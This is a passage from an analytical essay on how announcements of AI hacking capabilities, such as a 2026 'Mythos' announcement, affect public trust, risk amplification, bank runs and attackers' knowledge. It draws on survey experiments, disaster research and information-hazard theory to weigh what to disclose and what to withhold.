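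The last explanation is sample size. Researchers often give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a seven-point question is 1.4, then an effect of 0.23 standard deviations is about a third of a point. That is roughly the smallest difference that two groups of 300 people can reliably detect, where "reliably" means that the study would find a real effect of that size four times out of five. The calculation uses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance:

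smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group) = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.23

The experiments by Matzkin and colleagues had about 600 participants in each country, enough for two groups of 300. If trust truly fell by 0.12 standard deviations, a study of that size would detect it only about three times in ten, so finding no effect in one country is weak evidence against a small effect. Combining the three countries is more informative, because a single comparison of all 1,828 participants could detect a fall of about 0.13 standard deviations. The experiments make a large loss of trust in government unlikely, at least after a simulated attack, but they don't rule out a small one.

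### Warnings without an attack

In the summer of 2022, the FBI announced that it had stopped a cyberattack on a hospital in Boston. No equipment failed and nobody lost data or money. Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022) use the case in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* to argue that looking only for visible damage misses the political harm such incidents can do. Like a developer's announcement of a dangerous AI capability, the FBI's announcement described a danger that had not hurt anyone, but it involved a real attacker.

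Research on warnings about deepfake videos offers a closer comparison, because such a warning in effect announces a different capability. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) placed a short warning above a political video. It told viewers that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that a computer could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning was true, and it did not say that the video below it was fake.

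The first of their two experiments had 1,396 participants. In the video, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half the participants saw the real recording and the rest saw a deepfake of it. About half of each group also saw the warning. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was fake.

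The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points, but it also raised suspicion of the real recording by 0.73 points, or about half a standard deviation. People who read the warning became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used a real politician and only a real video. In the clip, from a 2002 debate, the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 people in the analysis all knew that he was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. Of those who saw no warning, 24.2 percent agreed that the clip was fake, compared with 34.6 percent of those who saw the warning. Average agreement rose by 0.26 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Although the warning made a true statement about technology, it also reduced the share of people who correctly accepted that Romney had ever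 supported access to abortion, by 14.1 percentage points.

If a warning about AI hacking works the same way, people will lose trust in well-protected systems as well as badly protected ones. There are two good reasons to expect a weaker effect, though. First, viewers saw the warning directly above the video and gave their opinion within a few minutes, whereas a customer might read about an AI model days before opening a banking app. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how fast the suspicion faded. Second, most bank customers have kept their money safely in the bank for years, while the viewers in the first experiment had never seen the politician before. However, Ternovski and colleagues also point out that people may see many such warnings in ordinary life, which could make the effect larger.

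The tone of a warning may change its effect. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested this on 1,790 Americans, using articles about online disinformation. One group read an alarming article about its dangers. Another read a balanced article that cited the same research in almost the same words but added evidence that disinformation reaches few people and persuades fewer. A control group read nothing.

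The control group already considered disinformation a serious problem, rating it 5.6 out of 7 on average. The alarming article raised the rating by 0.17 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations, an effect that a study with two groups of 300 people would usually fail to detect. The balanced article lowered it by 0.81 points. People who read the alarming article were also 0.19 points less satisfied with American democracy (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.37) and wanted somewhat stricter limits on online speech. Neither article affected how strongly people agreed that one should accept election results. The alarming article seems to have made people slightly more pessimistic about how democracy was working without making them less committed to it.

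The alarming article had little effect, perhaps partly because readers were already so worried that they had little room to become more so. The same may be true of people who have seen months of headlines about AI hacking, in which case a new announcement would add less to their worry than the first ones did.

Balance may not make a warning harmless. Another team ran a similar experiment with 2,177 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections, using infographics instead of articles. People who saw a graphic describing online misinformation as widespread were about 0.14 standard deviations less satisfied with democracy than people who saw no graphic. But people who saw a graphic saying that misinformation was rare and changed few minds were also less satisfied, by about 0.21. Perhaps they did not believe that graphic, which they rated as less credible than the others, or perhaps any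 mention of the subject reminds people of what they dislike about politics. Early results from a further experiment showed no effect of any version on satisfaction with democracy.

These studies suggest that a general warning about a technology can lower trust, usually by 0.2 standard deviations or less when people judge a familiar institution. Adding facts about the limits of a danger can make people less afraid of it, but their trust may still fall, especially if they doubt the reassurance. Experiments have also tested a more specific remedy called prebunking, which means giving people accurate facts before they encounter a false claim.

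### From readers to a whole population

All of these effects apply to people who had just seen a story or knew about an event. An announcer usually wants to know what will happen across a country, and that requires two more figures, the share of the population who take in the news and the share of the effect that remains after some time:

change in the population = effect among people who took in the news × share who took it in × share of the effect remaining

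The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a country with 50 million adults, where an announcement reduces the share who trust their bank's computer security. The middle and high cases start from a fall of 10 percentage points among people who take in the news, roughly the change that Ternovski and colleagues found with the Romney video. That is a high estimate for a bank, for the reasons given above. All other numbers in the table are assumptions or are calculated from assumptions.

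| Case | Fall among people who took in the news | Share who took it in | Effect remaining after four weeks | Fall across the country on the first day | Fall across the country after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 points | 10% | 10% | 0.3 points (150,000 people) | 0.03 points (15,000 people) |
| Middle | 10 points | 20% | 25% | 2 points (1 million people) | 0.5 points (250,000 people) |
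| High | 10 points | 60% | 100% | 6 points (3 million people) | 6 points (3 million people) |

In the middle case, the effect halves every two weeks. In the high case it does not fade, perhaps because new stories keep reviving it. After four weeks the effect is twelve times as large in the high case as in the middle one. Both cases start from the same experimental result, so the difference comes entirely from reach and fading, neither of which the warning experiments measured. An announcer who wants a better estimate should find out how many people saw earlier announcements and what they remembered a month later.

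"Taking in the news" needs a strict definition here. In the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, participants could not move on from the article for 30 seconds, and nearly all could say afterwards what it was about. Many people who see a headline on a phone give it far less attention, so counting everyone who scrolled past one would make the estimate much too high. But the calculation leaves out people who hear the news from friends, possibly in a more frightening form.

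Changes of this size are hard to detect in ordinary polls. If a pollster surveys 1,000 people before an announcement and another 1,000 afterwards, the margin of error on the difference is around 4 percentage points. The 2-point fall in the middle case is smaller than that margin, so the polls could show no significant change even though a million people had lost trust in their bank's security.

Whether that million matters depends on who they are. If they were spread evenly across every bank in the country, they would be 2 percent of each bank's adult customers, and most would probably do nothing. If a headline names one bank and most of them are its customers, that bank has a serious problem, even though the national average is the same. The estimate should also separate people by what they use and how worried they were beforehand, since the studies of American voters and Israeli hospital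 news both suggest that reactions differ in these ways.

The result is also a change in trust and not a measure of harm, because the calculation counts justified distrust along with the rest.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers showed people an announcement that an AI model can break into computer systems and then measured their trust in a bank, a power company or an election. An experiment that did this would be fairly cheap and could use four groups. One group would read unrelated technology news, and a second would read an announcement much like the one Anthropic published in April 2026. A third would read the same announcement with added facts about who can use the model and which fixes are already available. The fourth would read a news report that officials had called bank executives to an urgent meeting, because news outlets covered the officials' reaction as a separate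 story in April.

The questions should cover trust in the reader's own bank, in the vote count and in the government separately, because the earlier studies' results differed depending on which was measured. They should also cover what people plan to do, to distinguish good responses to the warning, such as installing an overdue update, from bad ones, such as withdrawing their savings.

The experiment could also test whether people's distrust is justified, using a comparison like the one between real and fake videos. Each participant would read short descriptions of two banks, one that installs security updates within days and requires a second login step, and one that does neither. The announcement helps people judge which bank to trust if it lowers trust mainly in the careless one, but only makes them more suspicious if it lowers trust in both equally.

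Detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,300 in all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch paid their participants the equivalent of £1 each, so one round at that rate would cost about £6,300 before the survey company's fees. The researchers would then need to question the same people again after two weeks and after two months to learn how quickly the effect fades. If a developer tested its own draft this way, thousands of strangers would read the news before the companies that need to fix their software. The developer could avoid this by inventing a company and a model, or by using an announcement that is already public.

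## Tracing how alarm spreads and when it can stop a service

A bank or a power company would probably not notice a fall of one or two points in public trust. The fall becomes dangerous if the news grows more frightening as people pass it on, or if the service can run out when many customers act at once. Researchers have studied both problems for decades, mostly in nuclear accidents, food scares and bank failures.

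### From an event to its ripple effects

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wrote that the radiation it released would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules and reduced the use of reactors worldwide. The researchers explained these wider effects through a process they called the social amplification of risk, in which media, institutions and individuals make a hazard seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it.

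The process starts with an event, which can be an accident or just the discovery of a danger. News of the event reaches scientists, public agencies, reporters, campaigners and groups of friends. Kasperson and colleagues call each of these an "amplification station", because each passes on only some of the information and adds its own interpretation.

Some news becomes more alarming than other news as it spreads. Heavy coverage, even if balanced, draws attention to a hazard. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Dramatic reports also add to alarm. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Symbols can have a similar effect, such as the mushroom cloud that many people associate with nuclear power.

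The public's response then depends partly on what the event seems to reveal. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everyone understands trains, while the small accident suggests that worse ones will follow. An AI model breaking into software during a test is this kind of event, even though it hurts nobody. Official reassurance can backfire for a similar reason. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that if regulators describe a contaminant in drinking water as a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those it will harm.

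Responses can have consequences, called ripple effects, for people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who made it. Ripple effects can also spread from one technology to another. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, describe workshops in which members of the British public distrusted assurances about removing carbon dioxide from the air because they had heard similar assurances about fracking ("they told us it was safe").

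Alarm can increase physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are among the riskiest plant operations. A hospital that installs an untested update the day after a frightening AI announcement takes a similar risk.

The events of April 2026 fit this sequence well. Anthropic's announcement was the event, officials and reporters passed it on, central bankers responded with alarm, and the fall in security companies' shares was a ripple effect.

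### When people play down a real hazard

The same process can make a hazard seem smaller than it is, an effect researchers call attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could get through a day worrying about every known risk. It becomes harmful when it stops people from protecting themselves. In the United States, the public reacted weakly to growing signs of opioid addiction before 2011, and the problem became a national emergency.

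Experts can start the process through what they choose to study. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on food and water because public concern about them was intense, although it knew that many people also breathed in the chemical from leaded petrol. The public therefore heard about tainted food but not about the air. Similarly, if an AI developer tests only how well a model finds new software flaws, its announcement will draw attention to those flaws and away from stolen passwords, which attackers were already using in 2025.

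Fear can also lead to neglect. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Bada and Nurse, 2019) reviews psychological research in which people who saw a serious threat but doubted they could do anything about it tended to deny the threat or reject the advice. Bada and Nurse think this describes the public's view of cyberattacks fairly well. An announcer who worries only about excessive alarm could therefore miss the more common failure, in which a small business reads that AI can break into anything and decides updating its software is pointless.

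### What the framework can't predict

The main criticism is that researchers can use the framework to explain a public reaction after it has happened, but not to predict the next one. They can always find a dramatic headline or a symbol to blame for a scare, and can also find a reason why nobody noticed a danger. A report for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the framework did not capture the complexity of risk issues in the UK and would need new concepts to have predictive power.

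Its creators have largely accepted this. In 1988 they called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left the question of prediction to "the test of time". In the 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues replied to critics that it is a framework and "not a predictive theory", and defended it as a way to organise evidence and form hypotheses that others can test. This defence is reasonable but limited. An announcer can use the framework as a checklist of who will pass on the news and whom it might affect, but not to estimate how many people it will frighten.

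Critics also object to the word "amplification" because it seems to imply that experts know the true size of a risk and everyone else distorts it. According to an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, critics have asked from the start what is supposed to be amplified. Kasperson and colleagues had written that no risk is simply "true" or "distorted", but they also defined their puzzle by comparing public reactions with expert assessments, so the objection has some merit.

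Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, suggest treating amplification as an accusation that one group makes against another. Their interviews and focus groups about animal diseases such as bird flu included farmers, vets, officials, journalists and mothers of young children. Each group found reasons why the others were exaggerating or playing down the danger. The researchers had expected ordinary people to correct their first impressions when they heard from experts, but found no sign of this. In their computer simulation, this mutual suspicion drove opinions much further apart and could leave people permanently more anxious after an outbreak ended.

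This describes the dispute over Mythos well. Nobody in April 2026 knew how much damage such models would do, so people who called the reaction hype and people who called it complacent had no agreed level of risk to point to. A developer that tells people they are overreacting is making the same kind of accusation, and should expect them to discount it.

### Passing the news from person to person

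Experiments can test part of the framework directly by passing a message along a chain of people. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) did this with triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose risks are disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers analysed 15 chains of up to ten people.

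Most of the facts disappeared quickly. In a chain the researchers present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also grew less alike. At the first position, about half the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth, 87 percent was missing. One chain ended with talk of breast-feeding and another with talk of Greenpeace protests.

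The tone lasted better than the facts, especially when it was negative. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24 percent of negative statements remained by the tenth person in the chain, compared with about 11 percent of positive ones. A message that began evenly balanced would therefore end up roughly two-thirds negative. Listeners also moved their own views a little under halfway towards the tone of what they heard, then passed on a version closer to their new opinion.

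People who thought chemicals were dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts of the message, while less worried people tended to drop the alarming parts. This link was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the study's simulations, a neutral message passed through a group of worried people soon matched the group's existing view. So the same announcement could become more frightening in one online community and less frightening in another.

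An obvious remedy is to give people the original facts again. Jagiello and Hills tested this in *Bad News Has Wings* (2018) with 154 people in 14 chains, who wrote messages instead of talking. Half the chains discussed nuclear power and half discussed food additives, which participants dreaded less. Each chain had eight positions and split into two branches at the sixth. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the four balanced articles that had started the chain.

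The articles improved accuracy: the sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements in the branch with them and 61 percent in the branch without. The sixth person with the articles also introduced many more new statements. But the researchers found no significant improvement in tone. In the nuclear power chains, messages in both branches were still more negative than at the start, and the branches did not differ reliably. The researchers suggest that people who had just read a peer's alarming message used the articles mainly to confirm it.

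Jagiello and Hills call the correction "ineffectual" in reducing bias, but their data don't support a claim that strong. Their test of tone compared seven people in one branch with seven in the other. By the rule of thumb used above for sample sizes, a comparison that small can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The test could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone.

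In the same study, messages about food additives did not become significantly more negative along the chain, so alarm doesn't grow equally for every subject. AI hacking is probably closer to nuclear power, because people can't see it or control it. Participants who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages and changed their own opinions less. This was a correlation, but it suggests that informing people before the news breaks may work better than correcting them afterwards.

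Stress does not necessarily make alarm spread more. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read the same triclosan articles and wrote a message for someone else. Stressed participants reported less concern about the risk and played it down in their messages.

Unlike the participants in all these experiments, most people who hear real news can look up the original. They may also hear the story from several people at once, including journalists whose job is to check it.

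### The warnings of June to August 2026

The months after the Mythos announcement show how a story changes as institutions pass it on. Later speakers added evidence only if they reported a new test, measurement or observation of real attackers. Someone who had read only Anthropic's April texts could have said everything else.

On June 22, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a statement on advanced AI (Five Eyes, 2026). They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They also connected security to market confidence.

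The agencies contributed a new observation about attackers rather than a laboratory result. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they reported that AI was already making intrusions more efficient. But CyberScoop noted that they did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for their forecast. Although the agencies may well know things they can't publish, outsiders still had to take the forecast on trust.

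News outlets changed the statement within days. The agencies had opened by saying that AI would improve defence over time. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* opened instead with models capable of "highly destructive digital assaults", and mentioned the help for defenders further down. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) referred in its headline to models "specialized for cyber attacks", although the agencies' forecast was about frontier models generally. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quoted the forecast accurately but attributed it to a Five Eyes oversight council. The same kinds of change appeared in the chain experiments, where reassurance moved down or dropped out and details shifted, but in this case anyone could still read the original.

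In July, Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, emailed technology, security and risk officers at the country's financial institutions. According to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe" for dealing with risks. The regulator added that its advice drew on existing guidance and that its focus was "not the technology itself" but how institutions managed the risks. The article nevertheless described regulators as "terrified".

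The quoted passages of OSFI's email contained no new evidence about what the model could do. The email was still useful because it specified which existing practices particular people should speed up. The article also mentions independent evidence from tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute, in which Mythos took over an entire network by itself.

A few days later, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan supplied the most memorable phrase, which became the headline of Cawley (2026), *'You're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos'*. Dimon's bank was among the first to use the model, so he may have had good reasons for concern, but nobody else can check them from a comparison with missiles. The comparison works as a symbol in the sense Kasperson and colleagues described, and people can repeat it long after forgetting who said it and why.

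Leaders of competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter on August 27 of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, CBS News reported. Their agreement makes the warning somewhat more credible, since a claim that only Anthropic made could have been advertising. But it is not an independent measurement, and all four companies sell AI or security products that defenders might buy in response.

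Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it from several sources. This makes sense only if the sources are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that AI will soon make hacking much easier, and each warning is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Four independent warnings should raise the odds to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or about 99 percent. If all four speakers relied on the same original test, the odds should rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

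The warnings of 2026 fall between these cases. The agencies and several of the companies could examine such models themselves, so their signatures on a warning are some evidence that it is true. But a reader who counted each headline as a new discovery would have become much too certain. Officials and executives who repeat a warning can prevent this by saying which parts they have checked and which they are passing on.

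### How a bank run works

Alarm is most dangerous to a service that has promised more than it can deliver at once. Banks are the standard example. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect one another to withdraw their money.

Suppose a bank owes 100 people $1 each. It holds $30 in cash and has lent out the rest. The loans will bring in $70 if the bank waits for borrowers to repay, but only $35 if it has to sell them today. The bank is sound, since its $100 in cash and loans matches what it owes.

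If 30 people withdraw, the cash covers them, and the $70 in loans will later cover the other 70. If 40 people withdraw, the bank needs another $10 today. To raise it, the bank has to sell loans that would have been worth $20. That leaves $50 for 60 people, or about 83 cents each. For any number of withdrawals *w* between 30 and 65:

amount left for each person who waits = (130 − 2*w*) ÷ (100 − *w*)

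| People who withdraw | Cash raised by selling loans | Value of loans left | People still waiting | Amount left for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0 | $70 | 70 | $1.00 |
| 40 | $10 | $50 | 60 | $0.83 |
| 50 | $20 | $30 | 50 | $0.60 |
| 60 | $30 | $10 | 40 | $0.25 |
| 65 | $35 | $0 | 35 | nothing |

Someone who expects few withdrawals can safely wait, but someone who expects 50 should hurry to the bank, even if they know that its loans are good and its computers secure. If everyone does this, 65 people get their dollar, 35 get nothing, and the rushed sale loses $35 that the borrowers would have repaid. In the full model, people who wait also earn interest, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because each person prefers to do what the others do.

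Diamond and Dybvig noted that almost anything could set off a bank run, including a gloomy government forecast, as long as everyone sees it and knows that others have seen it. A headline about AI and banks could therefore start a run among customers who don't believe it, if they think enough other customers do.

Officials are less likely to prompt customers to withdraw their money if they describe a danger to all banks than if they name one. If a model can break into software that every bank uses, moving money to another bank doesn't make it safer, and few people want to keep their savings in cash. But when a headline names one bank as weak, its customers can move their money elsewhere within minutes.

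### What deposit insurance changes

Insurance removes the reason to hurry. If the government guarantees all 100 people their dollar, a customer who waits gets as much as one who rushes, no matter how many others withdraw. In the model, the guarantee may cost the government nothing, because the run never starts.

A central bank can also help by lending the bank cash so that it doesn't need to sell its loans cheaply. After 40 withdrawals, the bank borrows $10 from the central bank. It later collects $70 from its borrowers, repays the $10 (ignoring interest) and has $60 for the remaining 60 people.

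Real deposit insurance has a limit, which in the United States is usually $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If 20 of the 100 people in the example were uninsured, all 20 could withdraw their money and the bank's cash would still cover them. If 60 were uninsured, a run could start again. Silicon Valley Bank was an extreme case in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure reported that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next.

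Deposit insurance also helps less in a cyberattack than in an ordinary bank failure. In the US, it pays out when a bank fails. It does not cover money stolen from an account, so customers depend on other laws and the bank itself to recover it. It also does not ensure that customers can pay their rent tomorrow if the bank's systems are down. Someone who trusts the insurance completely might still withdraw some cash for the week. Reassuring people after an AI announcement therefore takes some different facts than in a financial crisis, including who refunds stolen money and how people can pay if an app stops working.

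### Runs after cyberattacks

The International Monetary Fund reported in its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that cyberattacks had not yet caused a significant bank run, although smaller US banks had seen modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows after attacks. An announcement alone should normally have a smaller effect than a real attack.

Large banks also have sizeable reserves. In *Cyber Runs* (2019), Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger examined whether 12 major US financial institutions could cover a rush of withdrawals by big institutional depositors after a cyberattack. They concluded that the institutions held enough cash and easily sold assets to cover even a fairly extreme run.

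A cyberattack can stop a bank from sending payments even when it has the money. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020) that if this happened to one of the five most active US banks, the disruption would spread to 38 percent of the banking network on average, because other banks would be waiting for money that did not arrive. This would happen even if ordinary customers stayed calm, so a developer that warns banks about flaws in their payment software may prevent more harm than one that focuses on avoiding alarm.

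### Petrol and electricity

A rush of customers can empty petrol stations, much as it can empty banks. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline company to shut down its main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of stations ran out. Florida had queues and shortages too, even though it gets most of its fuel by sea.

Fuel stations can run out even if nobody hoards fuel in spare cans. As a rough example, imagine a town with 10,000 cars whose drivers normally buy 4 litres a day each, or 40,000 litres in total. If every car has room for another 20 litres and every driver tops up on the same day, they will try to buy 200,000 litres, which is five days' normal sales, and the stations will run out.

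An electricity grid, by contrast, keeps running when people doubt it. A worried customer can't withdraw next month's electricity, and one who buys a generator may use less from the grid. If ten million people plugged in their phones at once, each drawing 10 watts, they would add 100 megawatts, a small amount for a national system that supplies tens of thousands of megawatts. To decide whether public alarm could stop a service, an announcer can ask whether one customer's precaution leaves less for the next customer.

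If the people who run the grid become alarmed, though, they might disconnect equipment as a precaution or rush out an update that breaks something. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. Actual damage would also change the public's response. Bada and Nurse cite research showing that people react less to a cyberattack itself than to its effects, such as having no heating. The public would therefore have little to react to if an announcement caused no power cut.

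### Does the public panic?

Disaster research gives little support to the fear of public panic that often keeps officials quiet. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who began studying panic in the 1950s, and many later researchers found that people in fires, floods and earthquakes seldom lose control and flee without regard for others. More often, they look for information, stay with their families and help strangers. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher (2009) found that survivors of the 2005 London bombings described much more mutual help than selfish behaviour.

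People may be more likely to underreact to danger than to overreact. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, tested this in a 75-second online game with 2,480 people in 108 groups. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 to escape a possible disaster. Anyone who stayed when it struck lost everything. One player in every group knew whether it would strike, and players could send "safe" or "danger" signals to four neighbours.

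Players who could communicate escaped less often than isolated players when no disaster was coming, which saved them money. But they also generally escaped less often when the disaster was real, because false reassurance spread through the groups and drowned out true warnings. Experience helped groups in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, a related experiment with repeated rounds. False "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round of a disaster, but warnings spread further after that.

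This seems to contradict the chain experiments, in which bad news survived better than good. One explanation is that people in the chains only had to talk about triclosan, whereas players in the game had to pay to act on a warning and so had a reason to prefer good news. Patching a hospital's computers also takes time and money, so hospital managers may welcome reassurance too. But the game was short and the stakes were small, so it can't show how people would behave if their savings were at risk.

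Disaster research has a similar limit. Helping a stranger out of a smoky building usually requires little sacrifice, but each person who withdraws money early in a bank run may leave less for others. Customers can therefore join a run calmly and for good reasons, so the finding that people rarely panic does not mean that runs are rare.

On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning, customers were queuing outside its branches. At the time, deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90 percent of the next £33,000. Someone with £20,000 in the bank could lose £1,800 if it failed, so customers had good reason to queue. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the deposits on September 17.

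The guarantee worked because it removed customers' reason to withdraw. Telling them not to panic would have left the £1,800 at risk. The case also shows that news of official help can frighten people more than the problem they already knew about, which is a good reason to prepare a public explanation before calling bankers to a private meeting.

Some sociologists argue that officials are the people most likely to panic. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess describe leaders who fear public panic, cause it or panic themselves. An official who expects the public to behave badly may withhold facts that people need, and people may distrust everything that official says afterward. The silence before the 2016 US election partly fits this description because White House officials feared that a warning would undermine confidence in the vote.

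The argument is weaker for the Treasury meeting in April 2026. Officials there acted urgently, but they gave the banks useful work. Calling that panic would mistake a quick response to a real danger for a loss of self-control, as officials do when they misjudge the public.

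## Judging what attackers would learn and what to withhold

Customers can cause a bank run even if no one is hacked, but hackers read the same announcements and look for different things in them. What they learn depends mostly on how much detail the announcer publishes.

### Four levels of detail

In the least detailed announcement, a developer says only that a capability exists. The developer can add which kinds of system it affects, where a particular flaw lies, and how to exploit it. For the front-door lock described earlier, these levels of detail would be "a machine can now find weak spots in locks", "it works on front-door locks", the weak spot on one model, and the tapping technique.

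News that the capability exists gives attackers a reason to seek out or build such a model, and defenders a reason to patch faster. Serious attackers probably know already. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that the newest models' hacking skills followed a trend visible for nearly two years. By the summer of 2025, for example, a Google AI agent had found about 20 zero-days in widely used software. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic and five other large companies, and they may prefer people to see their models as unsurprising. But the earlier results were public. Silence would mainly have kept the news from people who don't follow AI research, such as hospital managers.

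The more narrowly an announcement describes the kinds of system affected, the more it can help attackers. Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser covered software that attackers were already trying to break into. If a developer instead announced that its model was unusually good at breaking into one type of insulin pump, attackers would know where to spend their time. Hospitals would benefit only if they could act on the warning, such as by disconnecting the pumps from the network. Without the announcement, someone else with a comparable model could make the same discovery, but might have to test many other devices first.

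The maintainer needs the exact location of a flaw to fix it. Most users need only the product's name and the version that contains the fix. Attackers who learn the location can skip the search. It is hard to know whether they would have found the flaw anyway. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, with rare access to a private collection of zero-days. They found that two groups rarely held the same one, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. That result is a poor guide now, because two teams that give similar AI models the same program may well find the same flaw.

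Publishing a working exploit mainly helps attackers who could not have written it themselves. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes attackers ranging from governments with large, skilled teams to thrill seekers who rely on tools that others have made public. A government can often turn a known flaw into an exploit without help. Defenders can use the exploit to test whether a patch works, but the maintainer can receive it privately for that purpose.

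The source of a method also affects its value to attackers. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that researchers at the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. The most common reason they rejected a collection of files was that it contained no exploit code, and AI-written fakes were common for famous flaws. Attackers who have to sort through this material would value one tested exploit from a leading AI company.

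### Attention hazards

A warning can help attackers even if it contains nothing new. *Information Hazards* (2011), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, since just knowing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially dangerous possibility, even one already public.

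Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one. Suppose a criminal group has 50 possible projects and can try only one. If it picks at random, it has a 2 percent chance of choosing the most damaging. Now suppose worried officials keep mentioning the same five projects, including the most damaging one. If the group picks at random from those five, its chance rises to 20 percent, even though the officials have revealed no secrets.

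Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. If a developer discusses its model's results on browsers, phones and payment systems but refuses to comment on water plants, people will wonder whether the model found weaknesses there. The developer can avoid this by withholding the same kind of detail about every system.

Bostrom deliberately did not estimate how common or serious these hazards are.

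### What came of al-Qaeda's interest

The standard example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent to the group's military chief on April 15, 1999. A journalist found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked chemical and biological weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make.

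His explanation may be incomplete. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* compares it with former CIA director George Tenet's view that al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, an attack was enough to draw the group's interest without any warning. But the article also identifies a warning that Zawahiri may have had in mind. In November 1997, US Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

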